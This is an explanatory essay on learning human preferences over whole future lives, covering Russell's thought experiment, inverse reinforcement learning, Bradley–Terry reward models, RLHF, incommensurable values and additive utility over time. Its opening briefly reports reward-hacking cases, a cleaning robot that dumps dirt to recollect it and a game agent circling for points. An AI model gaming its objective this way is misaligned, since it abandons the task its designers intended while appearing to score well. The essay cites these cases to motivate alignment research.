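# Learning what people prefer between whole future lives, rather than between present actions

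## Preferences over actions, moments and whole lives

Preference learning is the part of AI research that tries to get a machine to act on what a person wants when nobody has fully written it down. Researchers usually justify it by pointing out that written objectives tend to leave something out. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) gives two examples. A cleaning robot that earns points for picking up dirt can tip the dirt out and collect it again. A program that learned a boat-racing game by earning points drove in circles to collect more of them instead of finishing the race. Researchers therefore have the machine estimate a person's preferences from evidence, such as what she does or which of two things she picks, and act on the estimate.

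People have preferences about pizza, how to spend an evening and how their lives go. *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, proposed that a helpful machine should learn preferences between whole future lives, as if a person could watch a film of each life and say which she prefers. Russell avoids the word "values" because it suggests morality, and he wants the machine to learn everyday preferences too, such as those about pizza. Most methods in use learn from something much smaller than a whole life.

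### The law graduate and the orchestra

A law graduate who plays the viola has a traineeship waiting at a firm. An orchestra offers her a seat and wants an answer tonight.

She can have a preference about the act of signing the contract, which will start a quarrel with her parents, who paid for the law degree. She can also prefer how one stretch of time feels to how another does, such as a third year in the orchestra, with cheap hotels and a sore shoulder, or a third year at the firm, with long hours and a decent flat. And she can have a preference between the whole lives that could follow, including the friends she makes, her money, any children, and her hearing at sixty.

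A *preference over lives* is a ranking of complete future lives that takes into account everything in them that she cares about, including other people. Her answer tonight is a *momentary choice*, made about a present action before anyone can know its consequences. The same term covers a rating someone gives a present action or answer. She may dread signing, expect to dislike the third year, and still rank the musical life higher. These preferences are compatible because the first is about an action, the second about a period of her life, and the third about her whole future life.

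### Rankings, utilities and returns

A *trajectory* is a complete sequence of states and actions. It starts with a situation and what the person or machine does in it, then continues with the situation that results, the next action, and so on to the end. A robot arm's trajectory may last ten seconds. A person's whole future life is the longest trajectory she has to consider for her own sake.

A *preference relation* compares trajectories two at a time. Theorists usually require it to be complete, meaning that for any pair the person prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. They also usually require it to be transitive, so that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C.

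Completeness is a demanding assumption because being unable to compare two lives differs from being indifferent between them. If the graduate were indifferent between law and music, adding a slightly nicer flat to the law life should make it the preferred one, but we can easily imagine the graduate still being unable to choose. Transitivity can fail too. Russell describes a diner who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage. A robot waiter trying to satisfy these preferences could swap pizzas forever. It can still act on the consistent part of the diner's preferences, such as preferring any of the three pizzas to none. Similarly, a graduate whose ranking of law, music and teaching is circular may still strongly prefer all three to prison.

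*Utility* is a number attached to each option so that preferred options get higher numbers. If all we have is a ranking, the sizes of the numbers mean nothing, because 3, 7, 10 and 1, 2, 100 put three lives in the same order. Preferences among gambles give the sizes meaning. Russell asked his graduate students what chance of winning a billion dollars would tempt them to give up a certain ten million, and they said around 50 percent. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, a billion dollars had about twice the utility of ten million for them, though it is a hundred times the money. In the middle of the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved more generally that if someone's preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms, including transitivity, her choices maximise *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

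The same method works for lives, at least in theory. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so we can assign 10 to the graduate's life in a thriving orchestra and 3 to the life in which the orchestra folds after five years and she returns to law late and in debt. Suppose she would be indifferent between the ordinary law life for certain and a gamble with a 4 in 7 chance of the thriving orchestra and a 3 in 7 chance of the one that folds. The ordinary law life then has a utility of 7, since 10 × 4/7 + 3 × 3/7 = 7.

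Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system improves by trial and error, usually starts from smaller pieces. Its designers attach a number, the *reward*, to each single step of a trajectory. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, often with later steps counted for less. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on training robots, has the standard formula:

$$R = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r(s_k, a_k)$$

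Here r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and the discount factor γ sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. Three years with rewards of 5, 6 and 7 have a return of 18 if γ is 1, and 5 + 5.4 + 5.67 = 16.07 if γ is 0.9. Utility is a property of the whole trajectory, and a return is one way to calculate it. It is not obvious that such sums can reproduce everything a person cares about in a life.

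### Why she might choose against her own ranking

Suppose the orchestra actually has an 80% chance of thriving. Signing then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.6, against 7 for law, so she should sign, given her own preferences. But she has been reading gloomy articles about arts funding and puts the chance at 50%. That lowers her estimate of signing's expected utility to 6.5, so she declines. She still ranks the three lives the same way and declines only because she underestimates the orchestra's chances.

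Now suppose she has the right number, but her parents are in the next room. On calm reflection she would count tonight's quarrel as a loss of 1, which reduces the advantage of signing from 1.6 to 0.6. But with the quarrel minutes away, she gives everything after today half its weight, so signing comes out at 0.8 less 1, or −0.2, and she declines again. This arithmetic assumes that one can value the evening and the rest of her life separately and add them up, which is convenient here but contestable in general. Caring less about later years is not a mistake in itself. A discount she would stand by on reflection is part of her preferences, but she would not stand by this one.

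Russell gives a similar example, in which a careers adviser offers a school leaver a choice between "librarian" and "coal miner". She may not know how she feels about coal dust compared with book dust or whether the local mine will stay open, and she may be unable to work out how to make the best of either career. Her answer is therefore indirect evidence about her preferences, and Russell denies that such answers are "constitutive of those preferences". He adds that people hardly ever choose between lives. Instead, they choose the next step in something they have already begun, such as a sentence or a degree.

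An economist who identifies preferences with choices will object that this makes preferences too easy to invent. If the graduate declines the orchestra, in what sense does she prefer music? Russell partly meets the objection by granting that a preference with no effect on any actual or hypothetical choice would probably be meaningless. The account relies on hypothetical choices because the graduate will never face the choice between two films of her future. It must be true of her now that, if she did face it, she would pick one or be indifferent.

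### Learning from what people do

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a reward to each step, and searches for a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a high return. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the reward function from behaviour. Russell came to the idea in 1997 while discussing with two colleagues how to train a simulated insect to move like a real one. They got stuck because they did not know what flies and cockroaches were optimising, and so had no reward to train with.

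The method starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it as it observes behaviour. In Russell's example, a robot watches a woman book a flight and accept the window seat the airline gave her. If she had cared much about an aisle seat, she would probably have opened the seat map, so the robot assigns a higher probability to her being indifferent or liking window seats.

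An observer who thinks the graduate is equally likely to rank music or law higher sees her turn the orchestra down. If the observer assumes that people foresee everything and always act on their ranking of lives, the probability that she ranks music higher drops from 50% to zero, because someone who did would never decline. If the observer instead assumes that people who rank music higher would still decline 40% of the time, and people who rank law higher 90% of the time, the probability falls only to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%. (The percentages are invented.) The evidence is the same in both cases, so the conclusion depends largely on the observer's theory of how people go wrong.

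Critch and Krueger illustrate this with another law student. If she reads slowly and has a poor memory, failing an exam suggests a lack of ability, but if she is known for her excellent memory, it suggests that she did not much care about passing. False beliefs also make it hard to infer preferences from behaviour. Suppose a doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient with a history of severe reactions to it. An observer who assumes that the doctor has her facts right must conclude that the allergy has gone or that she means to harm the patient, when by far the most likely explanation is that she does not know about the allergy. More data would resolve only some of these ambiguities, because a reward of zero for everything makes every behaviour equally good and is therefore consistent with anything a person does.

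The method can still work very well. Russell's colleague Pieter Abbeel used it to teach a computer to fly aerobatics with model helicopters. Copying the human pilot's control movements failed because conditions in the air never repeat exactly, so the same movements can end in a crash. The algorithm instead inferred the path the pilot was trying to fly, then flew it better than the pilot, who has slower reactions and spends much of the time correcting small errors. It had recovered a preference over trajectories from behaviour. But the trajectory was short and an expert could fly it again the next day, whereas the graduate will choose a career once or twice.

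### Learning from comparisons

The alternative to watching people is asking them. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual reason for asking which of two things someone prefers: people often find it easier than putting a number on each, and do it more reliably. Their answers are still noisy, and the standard way of handling the noise is a rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the subject, sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength, and the judge's answers are a noisy reflection of those strengths. The chance that A wins is A's strength divided by the two strengths together. Write each strength as the exponential of a utility U and the rule becomes

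$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(U(A) - U(B)))}$$

If the utilities are equal, the judge picks A 50% of the time. If A's utility is higher by 2, the probability of picking A is 1/(1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 1/1.135, or about 88%.

The probability of choosing A depends only on the difference between the two utilities. Utilities of 102 and 100 produce the same 88% as 2 and 0, so the raw scores should not be read as absolute amounts of anything. The size of the difference measures how consistently people choose A, which is easy to confuse with how much they care. Someone who would always take the slightly better of two pens gets a large utility difference, just like someone with an overwhelming preference.

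A *reward model* is a learned function, now usually a neural network, that predicts which of two outputs or trajectories people would prefer. To train one, researchers collect pairs and record which item a person chose from each. The network scores both items, and the logistic function turns the difference between the scores into a probability for the choice the person made. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.13 if the network scored the chosen item 2 points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scored it 2 points lower. Training gradually adjusts the scores until the total penalty is small.

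*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, trains a system to score well on such a model. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes a loop that gathers comparisons of the system's recent behaviour, refits the reward model to them, and trains the policy on the refitted model. AI developers have used RLHF to turn language models into chat assistants.

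The rule does not specify what A and B are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies it to pairs of trajectories, with the return as U, and the mixed-demonstrations paper applies it to fragments of trajectories. For chat assistants, A and B are usually two answers to one prompt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, warns against treating people's judgments of these answers as ground truth, because people judge under instructions and time pressure, reasonable judges disagree, and a judge may reward confidence in an answer that is wrong. Suppose the graduate asks an assistant whether to sign. Someone who has never met her has spent a minute or two comparing replies to questions like hers and marked the warmer one as better. That person also made a momentary choice, without seeing the life that follows from the advice.

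The formula would work just as well whether A and B were signing and declining, the third year of each career, or two whole lives. The fitted numbers would be higher for law if they were based on what the graduate does tonight with her parents next door, but higher for music if they were based on her comparison of the law life with the life in a thriving orchestra.

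## Russell's thought experiment of two films of a future life

Russell introduces the two films on page 26 of *Human Compatible*, just after conceding that people cannot possibly behave rationally. He writes that our preferences cover the rest of our own lives and the lives of our descendants and of strangers, yet we cannot find the right moves on a chessboard, which is tiny and has clear rules. He blames this on the difficulty of the problem and thinks our preferences are less flawed than our choices. So he would not base a theory of helpful machines on the assumption that people act rationally, but he will assume that an adult has "roughly consistent preferences over future lives".

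Russell explains the phrase by imagining that you could watch two films, each showing a life you might lead, in so much detail that watching amounts to a virtual experience. You could then say "which you prefer, or express indifference". He repeats this almost word for word on page 173, where he proposes three principles for helpful machines. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should start out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour should be its ultimate source of information about them. In all three, "preferences" means how people would rank their possible future lives after watching such films.

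The films have to show how things come about as well as how they turn out. In a footnote, Russell describes someone who prefers outcome A to outcome B but would rather have B than get A with a machine's help. He says the machine should then decide not to help, unless perhaps it can do so in a way she could never detect. He adds that she may have preferences about undetectable help too. If the law graduate's assistant secretly wrote to the conductor and got her the seat, a film that began with her first rehearsal would leave out the assistant's help, which she might care about a great deal.

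The viewer does not have to rank the two lives by how pleasant they are. Russell thinks it perfectly rational to want a life of self-denial and to care only about reducing the suffering of others. Someone like that would compare the films mainly by what happens to other people.

### The weaker claim about catastrophes

Russell says his assumption may be stronger than necessary. If the only goal is to prevent intelligent machines from being catastrophic for the human race, it is enough that adults can recognise a catastrophic future when someone describes it in great detail. He argues that calling a future a catastrophe already implies that people definitely do not prefer it. Later in the book, he gives near-term extinction and the human battery farms of *The Matrix* as examples.

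This is much weaker than a complete ranking. Suppose there are a hundred possible futures, ten of them catastrophic. A complete ranking settles all 4,950 pairs. Someone who can only tell catastrophes from the rest can settle the 900 pairs that contain one of each, which leaves 4,005 pairs of acceptable futures and 45 pairs of catastrophes undecided. A machine that had learned only this much would keep the graduate out of a battery farm, but it would have no basis for a choice between acceptable futures, such as whether to include the orchestra.

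The weaker claim still requires a detailed film, because some bad futures result from steps that each look fine. Russell's example is the movie *WALL-E*, in which people live as passengers on a cruise ship run by machines. Any one person may find it pointless to spend years acquiring skills that machines already have, and if everyone reasons this way, humanity loses its autonomy. Russell expects well-designed machines to object to this and short-sighted, lazy humans to overrule them. People might therefore reject life on the cruise ship after watching the whole film but still choose each step towards it, in which case a machine that learned only from those choices would help them reach it.

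On page 189 Russell seems to return to the stronger claim. One of the assumptions he lists under the label "otherwise we might as well go home" is that humans care about what happens, by which he means that they have roughly coherent and more or less stable preferences about the future. Without that, he says, "beneficial" has no meaning. The two pages are compatible if they are about different goals. Preventing a catastrophe requires only the ability to recognise one, but a machine meant to be useful has to know something about the other 4,005 pairs. Russell assumes that people's preferences have this finer structure, but he offers no evidence for it in these passages.

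### Why ordinary choices are only evidence

Russell uses the films to replace a simpler definition of preference, on which people prefer whatever they choose. He argues against that definition by distinguishing several ways people can lack knowledge when they choose.

A person may not know what she prefers because she doesn't know her own tastes. Some people find the durian fruit sublime and others compare it to sewage, and Russell says he avoided trying it before publication so that he could honestly report not knowing which camp he belongs to. He can't find out just by thinking, but he could by tasting the fruit or by comparing his DNA with that of people who love it. A second reason is limited computing power. Russell can see every stone in two positions in the board game Go, but he can't tell which position he prefers because he can't work out where each one leads. The school leaver asked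 to choose between librarian and coal miner has both problems and also doesn't know what will happen to the local mine.

Russell says in a footnote that to answer properly, she would have to compare two probability distributions over complete futures, one for each career, assuming that she acts optimally within each. That assumption can affect which career she should choose. At her most pessimistic, the law graduate gives the orchestra a 50% chance of thriving. The thriving orchestra has a utility of 10 for her, ordinary law 7, and a late return to law in debt 3. Suppose she could also retrain as a music teacher if the orchestra folds, a life with a utility of 6. If she would retrain, signing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, which is higher than law's 7. If she would drift back to law in debt instead, signing has an expected utility of only 6.5. Her ranking of the separate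 lives is the same in both cases, so to choose well now she also has to predict whether she would make the better choice if the orchestra folded.

Someone who has watched both films knows whether the mine stayed open and what the coal dust was like. She doesn't have to plan, because the films show what she did, so she only has to compare the two lives.

Since the definition doesn't depend on what people believe about themselves, they can also be confidently wrong about their preferences. Russell imagines a woman called Harriet who is convinced she would hate durian and avoids it, until somebody slips some into her fruit salad and she loves it. A robot may know her preferences better than she does. If she were instead unsure about durian, a robot that could detect a strong genetic predisposition to dislike it would be nearly certain of her preference. This is attractive to anyone designing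 a helpful machine, but it also means that a person's sincere "no" is only one more piece of evidence.

Mistaken actions have to be interpreted in the same way. When Lee Sedol, a former world champion at Go, lost to DeepMind's program AlphaGo, he played one or more moves that guaranteed his defeat. AlphaGo could in some cases detect this, but it would have been silly to infer that he wanted to lose. Russell also describes an official who demands bribes for building permits because he can't afford to put his children through university on his salary. A machine that watches him should learn that he badly wants his children to be educated, and then look for ways to help him that don't harm anyone else.

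People also consider only some of the options open to them, because whatever they are doing is usually part of something bigger. Russell compares this to the nested subroutines of a computer program. While typing a sentence, he can choose how to continue after the colon, but it never occurs to him to stop and take an online rap course, or to burn down the house and claim the insurance. Some of the options he ignores might be better than finishing the sentence, but his commitments keep him from considering them.

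This affects how much a machine can learn from an action. If the graduate has a concert on Friday and practises on Wednesday, she is doing what nearly anyone with a concert on Friday would do, whether or not they wanted to be a musician for life. A machine that watches her practise learns about her routine but hardly anything about how she ranks future lives. Her decision to accept the concert may have been more informative. Russell concludes that learning preferences requires learning how human lives are structured, including the activities people engage in and how their near-term goals relate to their deeper ones. He calls these "tremendously interesting and demanding research questions" and doesn't claim to have answered them.

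### What the machine is supposed to do instead

Russell says the thought experiment is impossible to carry out in practice, so it should not be read as a plan for an elaborate simulator. People never get full descriptions of their alternative futures or the time to savour them. But he thinks that in many cases a clear preference would emerge long before anyone had filled in all the details.

The machine has to infer the ranking from behaviour. Economists infer preferences by offering people choices, and a car designer can learn a lot by asking customers to choose among paint colours, seating arrangements and battery capacities. Russell points out that this works for single choices between things whose value the customer can supposedly see at once, and that there is no obvious way to extend it to lives. For that, machines would need to observe people over time, through many choices with uncertain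 results. They could also use indirect evidence, such as books and broadcasts, which largely show people doing things and other people getting upset about them. Even an alien who visited while everyone was on holiday could infer from our carpets that we like soft floors, and from the vases we keep away from table edges that we don't want them to break.

Emotions are also evidence of what people prefer. If Harriet is furious that her daughter won't do her homework, a robot could learn that Harriet wants the girl to have better chances than she had herself. If Harriet slaps the child, the robot should usually attribute the slap to anger and poor self-control, not to enjoyment of cruelty.

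On page 178 of his book, Russell proposes that machines learn to predict, for each person separately, which life that person would prefer, while treating those predictions as uncertain and incomplete. This would require billions of models, which he thinks is feasible because Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles. Russell pointed Gardels to this passage when objecting to an earlier essay of his, an exchange Gardels describes in *Human-Compatible AI*, an article for the magazine *Noema*. Gardels had argued in the essay that AI alignment must recognise a plurality of beliefs and worldviews, because people have never agreed on one conception of the good life. Russell replied that nobody he knows in the field believes in a single universal set of values to install.

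### Can a preference exist if no choice reveals it?

Russell denies that choices constitute preferences, but he also says on page 177 that a preference means nothing unless it affects some actual or hypothetical choice. These claims seem hard to combine. The thought experiment mostly reconciles them, because picking a film is a hypothetical choice made with better information.

That leaves open whether picking the film would create the preference or reveal one that already existed. Russell appears to believe it would reveal one. He says there is already an answer to which life you prefer, "based on who you are now", just as there is already an answer to whether you will like durian. On this view a preference is a disposition that exists even if it is never tested, just as sugar is soluble even if it is never put in water.

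But sugar dissolves whichever side of the lump goes in first, and people may not be as reliable. Suppose the graduate would pick music if she saw the law film first and law if she saw the music film first. Russell's definition doesn't specify which showing counts. The right repair is probably to say that she prefers music only if she would pick it under every reasonable way of showing the films. But then, if her choice depends on how the films are shown, she no longer prefers either life, and she isn't indifferent in the usual sense either.

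The machine has a different difficulty, since it observes only actual behaviour and never the hypothetical choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), a critique of the idea that AI should satisfy preferences, cites a relevant result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. Even an observer who favours simple explanations cannot rule out, from behaviour alone, that a person is doing her best to get what she wants least. On that hypothesis, the graduate turned down the orchestra because music is what she wants most. The films would refute this absurd hypothesis, because by definition she prefers the life she would pick, but nobody can show them to her. The machine therefore needs assumptions about how people's choices relate to their preferences, and data about her choices cannot supply them.

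Russell accepts this. He says the relation between choices and preferences may be very complicated, and he asks psychologists and neuroscientists to help machines reverse-engineer it. He takes some comfort that children manage to learn what their parents want, but he notes that children have an advantage. A child can use her own mind as a model of her mother's, which a machine can't do. She can reason that if she wanted something, she would do exactly what Mum is doing, so Mum must want it.

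### Savage's one decision and Dewey's value learner

The idea that all preferences are ultimately about whole lives is older than AI. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), a founding work of modern decision theory, the statistician Leonard Savage wrote that in principle a person has only one decision to make, how to live, and could make it once and for all. She would list every policy she might follow for the rest of her life, consider how each would turn out in every possible state of the world, and pick the best.

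Savage thought it ridiculous to ask anyone to do this, since people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess that way. He retreated from this *grand world* to *small worlds*, simplified decision problems in which a person ignores most distinctions and treats a few results as final. In his example, Jones is deciding whether to buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or keep the money. The small world treats these options as three certain enjoyments, but they are gambles in the grand world, because the convertible is worth having only if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and he will regret buying any car if someone in the family falls ill and he needs the cash. Savage admitted that he had no rule for choosing a good small world and suspected that the choice depended on judgment and experience.

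Russell's coal miner is in the same position as Jones. The nested routines Russell describes remove nearly all the options from a real person's view, roughly as small worlds do for Savage's decision-maker. Savage sets the grand world aside because no person can decide in it, but Russell can keep it because his person doesn't have to. Her preferences are defined in the grand world, and the machine has to infer them from her behaviour in small worlds. The machine cannot search the grand world either. Russell makes the same point about optimal behaviour in general, and hopes only for machines that come close to the best possible with the computing power they have.

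A formal version of such a machine appeared eight years before *Human Compatible*, in Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). Dewey considered an agent that doesn't know its utility function and has to learn it. The agent evaluates complete *interaction histories*, meaning everything it does and observes from beginning to end. Lightly simplified, the value it assigns to an action a is

$$V(a) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \text{past}, a) \sum_{U} P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

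The outer sum runs over the complete histories h that could follow, each weighted by its probability given the past and the action. The inner sum runs over the candidate utility functions U. For each history, the agent weights the utility that each candidate assigns to it by that candidate's probability given everything in that history.

The agent has a reason to learn because the probabilities of the candidate utility functions depend on the whole history, including the part still to come. Suppose an assistant considers two utility functions equally likely for the graduate. Both assign 7 to the history in which it helps her into law. The first assigns 10 to the history in which it helps her into the orchestra, and the second assigns 4. If the assistant acts at once, law is worth 7 and the orchestra is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If it first asks a question that will settle which function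 is right, it will choose the orchestra if the first is right and law if the second is, for an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5. So it asks, unless asking would reduce utility by more than 1.5.

This is close to Russell's second principle, but Dewey's histories contain the agent's own actions and observations, whereas Russell's films show the person's life. If the graduate becomes miserable in a way the assistant never observes, its history stays the same, so no utility function defined on that history can depend directly on her misery. The designer has to hope that the agent's observations are a good enough record of her life.

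Russell traces one way of treating uncertainty about preferences to the game theorist John Harsanyi's papers of 1967 and 1968. He notes that this uncertainty can be expressed as ordinary uncertainty about the world. Instead of saying that he doesn't know what he likes, he can say that he certainly likes likable things but doesn't know which things are likable. The two statements are formally equivalent.

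### Lives that a person cannot compare

Savage and Dewey both assume that every pair of options has a ranking. Savage made this part of his first axiom. Dewey's agent can be unsure which utility function is correct, but each candidate gives every history a number, and any two numbers can be compared. The agent can therefore believe that the graduate prefers music, prefers law or is indifferent, but not that she has no ranking of the two.

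Russell's viewer can say which film is better or that she is indifferent, but Russell doesn't give her the option of saying that she cannot compare them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to this kind of assumption. They argue that when researchers represent a person's preferences with a single utility or reward function, they assume that her preferences are complete and neglect the possibility that her values are *incommensurable*, meaning that no common scale measures them all.

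The slightly nicer flat that doesn't lead the graduate to prefer law is an example of the small-improvement argument, which philosophers use to test for this kind of gap. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz discussed a very similar choice between a career in law and one as a clarinettist.

A defender of the films can reasonably reply that the graduate may have a preference but not know it, because she can't picture either life well enough. Adding a nicer flat to one life would then leave her just as hesitant, in the same way that adding a pound to one of two sealed envelopes wouldn't tell us which holds more. On this reading, the test detects her ignorance of her own preference, and watching both films would remove it.

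A graduate who watches both films might discover which life she prefers, and Russell's comparison with durian suggests he would expect this. But the durian question is an easy one, since it asks whether a single experience is pleasant. After both films, the graduate could know exactly what the concerts, the children and the money were like and still have no view on how much of one makes up for how much of another. More footage wouldn't help her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, partly by deciding how to weigh values against each other, if they are willing to weigh them at all. If that is right, then in hard cases the viewer has to make up her mind after the films end, and the machine had no earlier answer to discover. Viewers probably discover some preferences and construct others, but we don't know how often pairs of lives that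 real people might lead would leave a viewer unable to choose.

Russell replies to a related problem, that of a diner with circular pizza preferences, by saying that the robot can still act on the consistent part of them. We can extend this reply to the graduate to some extent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention utilities with several components as one way to represent incomplete preferences. We can give each life two numbers, one for security and one for music, and say that she prefers one life to another only if it is at least as good on both counts and better on one.

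| Life | Security | Music |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 8 | 2 |
| Law with a nicer flat | 8.1 | 2 |
| Orchestra | 4 | 9 |
| Prison | 0 | 0 |

Law with the nicer flat is better than plain law, and every other life is better than prison. Neither law life is better or worse than the orchestra life, as the test found. The numbers are invented, and a real life would need many more than two. A robot using this ranking should never steer her to prison, or to plain law when the nicer flat is available. It can let her choose between law with the nicer flat and the orchestra.

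The graduate is easier to help than the diner in one respect. The diner would rather have a different pizza whichever one the robot serves, but if the graduate ends up in the orchestra, she prefers no other life on the list. A series of swaps can still leave her worse off. She could swap the law life with the nicer flat for the orchestra, and then swap the orchestra for the law life without the nicer flat. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they lose her the flat and gain her nothing. To avoid this, the robot only has to remember which lives she has already turned down and refuse to move her to anything worse than one of them.

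The weakness of the pizza reply is that it requires the robot to detect the gap. A robot that assumes complete preferences will fill the gap with a number without registering that it has done so. Suppose the graduate is made to choose between law and the orchestra many times and picks each half the time. The Bradley–Terry rule, which turns differences in utility into probabilities of choice, then gives the two lives equal utilities. If the nicer flat adds 0.1, the rule predicts that she will pick law with the flat 52.5% of the time, which is close enough to 50% to look like an excellent fit. But a machine that maximises utility will choose law with the flat every time, so it will decide her career on the basis of the flat. Being uncertain about her utility function wouldn't prevent this, because every function it considers also assumes that her preferences are complete.

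Russell's later exchange with Gardels doesn't close this gap. Gardels was worried about incommensurable differences between cultures, and Russell answered that a machine maximising the sum of everyone's utilities would reflect them automatically. Its choices would follow communitarian values where they affected only Chinese people and individualist values where they affected only Americans, assuming each group holds those values. Conflicts between groups would require trade-offs, whoever made the decision. This is a reasonable answer about differences between people, but the machine can add up utilities only if each person has one, and the graduate's difficulty arises even when only one person is involved.

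Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learning a reward function is suitable only for narrow tasks, in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. They think a general-purpose assistant should aim at the ideal of a good assistant rather than at satisfying its user's preferences. This is sensible in the graduate's case, since a good adviser might describe both lives carefully and then let her choose. But the adviser would still need to know a lot about what matters to her, and most of what Russell says about evidence would apply to learning this.

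Even the two-number ranking puts prison at the bottom, because prison is bad in every respect. Russell's cruise ship is a harder case. Its passengers are comfortable and secure, but they have lost their competence and independence. If the ship scores 10 for comfort and 0 for independence, and an ordinary life scores 6 and 7, the ranking puts neither above the other. To recognise the ship as a catastrophe, a viewer has to judge that no amount of comfort makes up for what is missing. Russell's weaker claim about catastrophes therefore still requires people to weigh unlike values against each other, at least when the difference is this large.

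## When a ranking of lives can be built from the value of single moments

Comparing lives means weighing one year against another, as well as comfort against independence. A return does this by giving each moment a number and adding the numbers up. Russell doubts that a person's preferences have to work like this. In his example, Harriet chooses between two sequences of pleasure scores, [10, 10, 10, 10, 10] and [0, 0, 40, 0, 0]. The first adds up to 50 and the second to 40, but she may prefer the second, and no law of mathematics requires her to go by the sum. Russell says that researchers first summed rewards because it was mathematically convenient, and only later justified it with technical assumptions that need not hold in reality. Economics has a similar history. *Choquet expected utility across time* (2019) credits the discounted sum to Paul Samuelson and notes that its axioms came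 later, from another economist, Tjalling Koopmans.

Harriet's choice doesn't rule out every sum. Discounting can't explain her choice, because for any discount factor γ, years one and five together weigh at least twice as much as year three, and so do years two and four. The first sequence therefore always has the higher return. But she may count intense pleasure for more than its score. If the value of a moment is its score squared, the first sequence is worth 5 × 100 = 500 and the second 1,600, so the sum ranks the second higher, as she does.

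A ranking of lives is *additive* if we can give each single period a value so that ordering lives by their total value gives the same ranking. One preference is easy to fit, so additivity usually fails only when no one set of values fits several preferences together. Suppose Harriet judges a sequence by its best year. She prefers [10, 10, 0, 10, 10] to five zeros, so the four tens must be worth more than the four zeros they replace. If we raise the third year to 40 in both sequences, she becomes indifferent, so the same tens must also be worth exactly as much as the zeros, and no values satisfy both requirements.

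### Independence between periods

An additive utility for a life with T periods has the form

$$U(x_1, \dots, x_T) = u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + \dots + u_T(x_T)$$

Here x₁ is what happens in the first period and u₁ is the value function for that period. The functions may differ from period to period, so a year of travel can be worth more at twenty than at seventy. If two lives have the same third year, u₃(x₃) appears in both sums and cancels, so that year can't affect which of the two lives she prefers.

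*Preferential independence* is the general version of this condition. Divide the periods of a life into two groups. Let a and b be two ways the first group could go, and c and d two ways the second could go. Then

$$(a, c) \succsim (b, c) \quad \text{exactly when} \quad (a, d) \succsim (b, d)$$

where ≿ means "at least as good as". Every additive ranking satisfies this for every way of dividing the periods. The economist Gerard Debreu proved a converse in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, which he published in 1960. If the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, at least three periods make a difference to it, and every group of periods is independent of the rest, then an additive utility exists. Continuity means that tiny changes in a life don't cause jumps in how good it is. The theorem also assumes that what happens in a period can vary smoothly, as income can.

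The proof constructs a scale for measuring value. It starts with a small improvement in year one, such as a slightly higher income, and an improvement in year two that she would consider equally good. Each counts as one unit. A year-one income that alone would be as good as both improvements together counts as two units. Repeating this marks off equal steps in both years, and independence ensures that the steps stay equal whatever the other years contain. With only two periods, independence does not guarantee this, so the proof needs a further condition that the trade-offs are consistent with one another.

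A life of five years has 30 groups of periods, so checking every group would be tedious. Terence Gorman, another economist, later showed that if two overlapping groups are independent, so are their union, their overlap and the parts they don't share. Checking the four pairs of neighbouring years is therefore enough for a five-year life.

Preferential independence rules out any preference in which one period changes the value of another. Qin and Rommeswinkel (2017), in *Conditionally Additive Utility Representations*, list satiation, addiction and habit as reasons why preferences over time might violate it. A third year touring the same six cities may be worth much less than the first, and a year of unpaid practice may be valuable only if a year of concerts follows. The condition still allows some preferences about the shape of a life, because someone who wants her best years to come last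 can give later years more weight. Experiments can test whether real people's preferences satisfy the condition.

### Stationarity and discounting

Independence allows a different value function for each period, whereas the standard return uses the same reward function in every period and multiplies later rewards by powers of γ. Getting from the first form to the second requires *stationarity*, which means that if two plans have the same first period, removing that period and moving everything else one period earlier must not change how the person ranks them.

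Consider an endless future with an additive ranking. For plans that share their first year, only the terms from u₂ onwards matter. Stationarity says that these terms must rank what remains just as u₁, u₂ and so on would if it all happened a year earlier. Since additive values are unique apart from their zero and unit, each function must be a rescaled copy of the one before, and the rescaling factor must be the same throughout. Leaving out constants, u₂ = γu₁, u₃ = γ²u₁ and so on, which gives

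$$U = u(x_1) + \gamma u(x_2) + \gamma^2 u(x_3) + \dots$$

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that simple postulates about an infinite future, including continuity and stationarity, logically imply impatience for broad classes of plans. Discounting therefore follows from other assumptions here, although people often treat it as a psychological fact. The sum of yearly values shows roughly why. If every year is worth 1 and there is no discounting (γ = 1), the total is infinite, and adding a good year doesn't change it.

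Stationarity is a strange requirement for the preferences of someone who will die. The graduate may want to play in an orchestra in her thirties and teach in her sixties, when her hearing is worse. This preference can be additive, with a different value function for each age, but it isn't stationary.

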